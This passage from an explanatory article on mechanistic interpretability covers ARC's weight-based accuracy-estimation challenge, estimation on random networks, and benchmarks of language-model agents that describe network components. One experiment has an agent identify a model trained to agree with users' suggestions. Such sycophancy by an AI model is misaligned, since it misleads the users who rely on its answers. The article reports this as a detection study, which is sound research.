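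ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version, so the trained network may solve the task differently.

The five formulas did not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, partly because most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so researchers cannot isolate small groups of them as they did with neurons 2 and 4. The weight-sparse language models described earlier avoid this problem by design. The formulas are also approximate, including those for the four neurons that feed into neuron 1, and errors matter more in neurons with more complex calculations. An estimate of the network's accuracy would have to include the combined effect of these errors, which ARC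 has not worked out.

Researchers also cannot resort to checking every region. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so the ten-parameter network has four on-off values, while a network with 16 neurons and ten steps has 160, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Many of these never occur, but the number of regions still tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each weight takes 32 bits, the larger network's 432 weights contain 13,824 bits. An explanation that used one bit for each of 20,000 regions would be longer than the weights.

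ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because running the network once takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs, or about three million multiplications, estimate the network's accuracy with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's squared error over many altered versions of the network.

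### Progress on the challenge

Some readers of the post made progress on the 432-parameter network. One found that the inputs that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% on some subsets. It agrees with ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7, because when one number is left out, the largest remaining number is the largest so far or, if that was the one left out, the second-largest. It also covers neuron 8, for which ARC had no formula. However, the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not studied how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

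Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network became 100% accurate when all inputs except the largest two were set to zero. Its errors on ordinary inputs therefore come from interference by the smaller numbers. Almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the neurons without formulas also contribute to it. The network also seemed to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers came first.

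Keane later described how the network encodes the position of the second-largest number. The neuron values follow a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle reached on the spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment distinguishes which of the two largest numbers arrives first. Another participant in the discussion thought that Keane was getting close, but that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such regularities from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then reported that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large input. Between large inputs, the network behaves almost linearly, and one can combine several steps into a single matrix. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge.

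ARC has worked on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure that an account could miss. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. More precise versions also track higher-order statistics, which measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling across a wide range of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

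The method's advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. ARC opened a public contest in 2026 to improve on it, and said that estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The first phase used random networks with 32 layers. In August, the contestant jamesrahenry reported in *predicting a network without running* that carefully chosen samples did better than purely analytic methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used wider networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to submissions on 17 October.

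These results address a different problem from that of the 432-parameter network, whose accuracy depends entirely on what it learned. ARC hopes to start from estimates for random networks and adjust them at each training step, but it does not yet know how to describe learned structure in a form it can use in an estimate. The ARC researcher who discussed the meaning of "mechanistic" writes that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

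### Does an accurate estimate amount to understanding?

ARC's standard may measure something other than understanding, since an accuracy estimate is one number and a program might calculate it without anyone learning how the network works. ARC largely accepts this objection, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" as interpretability. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the contest also reward methods that improve understanding separately from those that score best, which would be unnecessary if the same methods always did both.

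An accurate estimate, like a proved bound on accuracy, is not a full input-output account of each neuron, because errors in two descriptions might cancel out. Conversely, the finding that neurons 2 and 4 track a running maximum is true and useful even if it does not improve the estimate.

The standard may be too strict as well. The account of modular addition predicts what most of the neurons do on every input, but the researchers obtained the neurons' formulas by fitting them to observed outputs. Under ARC's rule, that is not a deduction from the weights. Small networks may also be unusually hard to explain for their size. A network with 16 neurons may have to use each one for several purposes to do a task for which the handmade solution uses 22. A larger network with more neurons than it needs might have a simpler description.

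ARC's main reason for the standard is that researchers have been unclear about what counts as an explanation, and have preferred partial accounts of very complex models to full accounts of slightly complex ones. A numerical target makes the missing parts harder to overlook. For example, trying to calculate the accuracy from the formulas for five neurons shows that they are less complete than they look. ARC also argues that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should expect to understand these networks first. That argument applies only to full understanding, which researchers may not need if they want to know one component's role or detect one kind of failure.

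Another practical reason is that sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples, but an estimate deduced from the weights can be made without observing one. Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, although they tested this only on random networks. For this purpose, ARC cares more about matching the accuracy of sampling than about full understanding as surprise accounting defines it. It generally expects matching sampling to be easier, but would still regard doing so on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough.

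## Using language-model agents to describe components

Full accounts may be rare because each one takes so much skilled work. *Copy Suppression* is an entire paper about one attention head, and GPT-2 small has 144. If that work is the main obstacle, language-model agents could remove it. These are language models that can write and run code, read the results and choose their next experiment.

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because every experiment runs on a computer and interventions can test the findings. But Tan argues that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

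### The working loop

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE. It starts from a circuit that someone has already located and works through the components one at a time:

1. The agent decides what to look at, such as a head's attention pattern, then writes and runs the code and summarises the result.
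2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It designs an intervention that should support or refute the proposal, and runs it.
4. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent makes a new one. After three rounds without success it moves on, and keeps its latest proposal as a tentative explanation.

One test network outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent found that the first MLP's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its output for any other token, while its outputs for the other tokens were at most 0.07 apart. It proposed that this MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with the output for a "c", which moved the network's answer about 97% of the way to the one it gives when that token is a "c".

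### Networks built from known programs

Grading an agent's descriptions requires knowing what each component does, and nobody knows this for ordinary trained networks. Khan and colleagues therefore used 84 networks from InterpBench, an earlier collection whose designers chose the components' roles in advance.

First, someone writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. The program for the fraction task has one line that checks whether each token is "x" and another that averages the results over all positions so far. Second, a compiler called Tracr converts the program into the weights of a transformer and records which component carries out which line.

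Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so the third step trains a new transformer to imitate the compiled one. The training objective rewards matching the compiled network under interchange interventions and penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. The resulting "semi-synthetic" transformer has weights that resemble those of an ordinary trained network, but each component in the circuit still corresponds to a known line of the program.

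Khan and colleagues wrote a short description of each of the 163 components and gave each one a tag. An MLP can be an indicator (which detects a property), a mapper (which transforms each input separately) or a combiner (which merges several signals). A head can be an aggregator (which summarises several positions) or a router (which copies something from one position to another).

These networks are easier to explain than language models. The average circuit has two components and the largest has ten. The training also discourages backup components and functions shared across several heads, which cause much of the difficulty in explaining real models.

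### Scores for tags, descriptions and tasks

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as judges. Each judge graded every description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two grades counted.

| Model | Correct tags | Mean description score | Tasks named correctly | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
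| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%, without any experiments. Qwen's 67% is barely above that baseline, which fits its poor descriptions.

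Agents also named the overall task more reliably than they described the components. With Gemini, HyVE named the task correctly for 83% of the networks, but its component descriptions scored only 0.59 on average. It could do this because it was given five input-output examples for each network and told to rely on them if they conflicted with the roles it had found.

A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also shows that an agent that names a network's task correctly may know nothing about its components. On 31 of the networks, Claude Code and HyVE, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each named 77% of the tasks correctly. But Claude Code performed an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

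### Weak tests and broken code

The three stronger models rarely misread the evidence in their initial proposals. In a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers judged that 16 of each model's proposals followed fully from what the agent had observed. More failures occurred during validation.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed, often because of mistakes about the shape of an array or the extra token that marks the start of a text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always produced working code, but its tests addressed the exact claim less often. (These ratings of the tests are rough, since the two human graders agreed only moderately about them.)

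The fraction network shows how a weak test can miss an error. Its second component is a head that attends equally to all positions so far and averages the "x" signals. One agent's description got the averaging right but added that the head attends more to positions containing "x". That can't be correct, because for c, x, a, equal attention gives the correct fraction of 1/3, while twice as much attention to the "x" would give 2/4. An agent proposed to test this head by mean-ablating it and checking whether the output stopped following the fraction. The output would stop following it under either description, so the test could not have caught the mistake.

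When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the description scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so the tests were evidently correcting few of the agents' errors. Even a correct first guess still needs a test, because without one there is no reason to believe it.

### Ten components of Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a naturally trained model, using a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses for sums of the form A + B + C. They ran their own experiments to determine reference roles for ten components. Four of the ten are misleading, because their outputs appear to favor the right answer under the logit lens but removing them hardly affects accuracy.

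| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the semi-synthetic networks but the worst here, because it often treated a suggestive logit-lens result as proof that a component mattered. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a good score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee good descriptions of a trained network.

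The loop worked well on head 16.1. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed that this head was the main carrier of the third number, C. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so the agent rejected that idea and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed 16.1 together with two other heads that carry C, and accuracy fell further than when only those two were removed. In the researchers' own experiments, removing 16.1 after the other two cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. An agent can therefore detect self-repair if it tests combinations of heads.

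Even so, "backup carrier of C" describes the head's role in only one task. The grading did not cover how much the head writes or what it does on text without sums.

### Published circuits as an answer key

An alternative to building networks is to test whether an agent can reproduce published findings. Haklay and colleagues tried this with six circuits, including the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and write its own test sentences. It made about 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds.

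The researchers compared the agent with a single-pass system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and had to write its explanation immediately. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published roles. The agent had no consistent advantage over the single-pass system.

This could mean the agent learned little from the extra experiments, but the grading would also miss much of what it did learn. Each circuit had only two to seven published roles to choose from, and a vague explanation counted as much as a precise one if it was closest to the right role.

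A more basic problem was memorization. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles, including all three Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads, though it put two extra heads among the Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

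The agent's memorisation of the published findings was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and its answers were imperfect. For some other circuits, the model did not report knowing the findings but could still guess much of the answer from the task alone.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed each true result with a randomly rearranged copy of it:

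$$\text{result shown}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{true result}+\alpha\,\text{rearranged result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance. But the agent might have used the results mainly to recognise a role it had read about, and noise would disrupt that too.

Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out the two InterpBench networks for the indirect-object task. They also chose a circuit for the Llama case that was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. That protection is temporary because later models can learn the published roles.

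Scoring an agent's descriptions against published roles would be a weak test even if the agent had no memory of those roles, because they may be incomplete or wrong, like the "previous-token" label for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. An agent that reports the exceptions to this label may score lower than one that repeats it and gets full marks, so a low score might mean that the agent's description is either worse or better than the published one.

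In the weight-swap test, which does not use human descriptions, the agent's groups of heads were on average less coherent than the researchers' on all five tasks tested.

### Results with newer models

Models improved quickly during 2026, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do. Nobody appears to have published results for the newest models on Khan and colleagues' benchmark, but several recent studies test related skills.

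In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three bugs in each of 42 trained networks and asked agents to repair them by editing the weights, without any training. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and Claude Fable 5.2 recovered 33%. No model released before September 2026 could repair more than one of the networks. The benchmark scores the repaired network, though, and an agent can succeed without describing any component.

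Reading a network's weights is closer to describing its components. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did from their weights alone. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, using more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. In one experiment, the model received the middle layers of three small transformers that predict text one character at a time. The model could do calculations on the weights but could not run the transformers.

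Claude Opus 5.5 included the correct induction head in all 15 attempts. It did so by multiplying out the heads' QK and OV circuits and checking which heads feed into which, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. But in one network it never found the strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it assumed such heads must be in the first. It also gave "English" as the training data all 15 times, although one network was trained on Python and another on romanised Japanese.

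In another of Kundu's experiments, the agent had to identify which of two language models had learned to agree with the user's suggestions, and which head was responsible. It picked the right model every time, with or without a tool for viewing attention patterns. The heads it named with the tool passed a preset attention test in all six runs, while those it named from the weights alone failed in all six. The test measured where the heads attend, but the agent's claims from the weights were about what the heads write, so failing the test doesn't refute them. Kundu did not test those claims by ablation, so they remain unconfirmed even though the agent picked the right model.

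The most complete account that agents have produced is of a Breakout-playing network whose weights were set directly by a language model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), two agents translated this network into Python within about six minutes, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The agents also assigned a role to every active unit in the first layer: two track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land.

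That network was effectively a program already, with only about 4% of its weights in use. Agents did much worse on networks that had learned their games through training. One of these networks played Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the hitting action as one to avoid.

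The layout was the easy part. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that, for similar networks, three lines of Python turn the first layer into a map of where each kind of object appears.

Agents are also better at finding what activates a unit than what the unit does. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search 131,072 sparse autoencoder features for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 for distinguishing relevant texts from others, compared with 99 for features chosen by experts. But when the researchers used the features to push the model towards the concept, the best agent scored 31 and the experts 58. The agents often misinterpreted their own measurements.

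### What cheap labour changes

Money is no longer much of an obstacle. HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per network with the three commercial models, or roughly $0.20 to $0.90 per component. At that rate, one attempt to describe each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would cost between $30 and $130, although experiments on ordinary text would need more computation than experiments on tiny networks.

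Agents can do tedious work that researchers tend to skip, such as rechecking an old label on hundreds of texts, testing a head outside its original task or repeating an experiment with another form of ablation. Goedecke thinks a skilled human could do everything in the original weight-reading study. Even if that is true, there are far more components than skilled humans, and Goworek and colleagues argue that agents can be useful for repetitive inspection without being better at it than people.

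More time can help an agent a lot when it has a reliable score to work towards. On nine of the problems in *Bench the Weights*, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. There is no such score for a description of an attention head until researchers agree on which inputs it must cover, how to measure its error and how long it may be.

Agents still have difficulty with interactions between components. Faro and colleagues designed their bugs so that fixing one alone recovers less than 20% of the lost performance. Agents usually located the bugs, but often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved. A researcher who tests the inputs to an AND gate one at a time can similarly dismiss an input that matters. Agents can try more combinations than people can, but the number of combinations doubles with every component added.

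Agents cannot produce a short description of a component if none exists. For many attention heads in the program-synthesis study by Hayes and colleagues, no program predicted the head's attention well. Better programs may exist, or those heads may not follow a compact rule. Further attempts would settle the question only if they found such programs. Agents are also limited by the available methods. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly improved the work of interpretability agents.

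Descriptions that take little effort to produce also create more work for whoever has to check them. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, automates part of the review by checking whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalise. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers could not tell a proposal that passed a test from one that HyVE kept only because it ran out of attempts.
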